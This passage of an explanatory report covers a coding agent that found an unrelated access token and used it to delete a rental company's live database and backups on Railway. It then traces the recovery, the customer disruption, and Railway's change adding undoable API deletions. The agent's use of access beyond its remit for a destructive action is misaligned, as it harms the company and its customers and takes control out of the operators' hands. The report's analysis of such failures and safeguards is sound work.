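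The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. The agent used it to delete the volume in a single call, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact, so this is weak evidence of what caused the mistake.

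The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some recent customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still charging them.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on which interface the agent used. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

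Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that on Sunday Crane announced the data had been recovered. He said that Railway's chief executive had restored it within 30 minutes of stepping in. The deletion had looked irreversible to PocketOS because the company couldn't use those backups itself. It didn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, since PocketOS needed someone else's help. The recovered data also couldn't undo Saturday's disruption, and any bookings that customers had entered since the first restore would have needed merging with the recovered database.

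Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice from 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The delay would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion on its own, because Crane noticed it almost at once. It would not help a company that discovered a similar mistake three days later.
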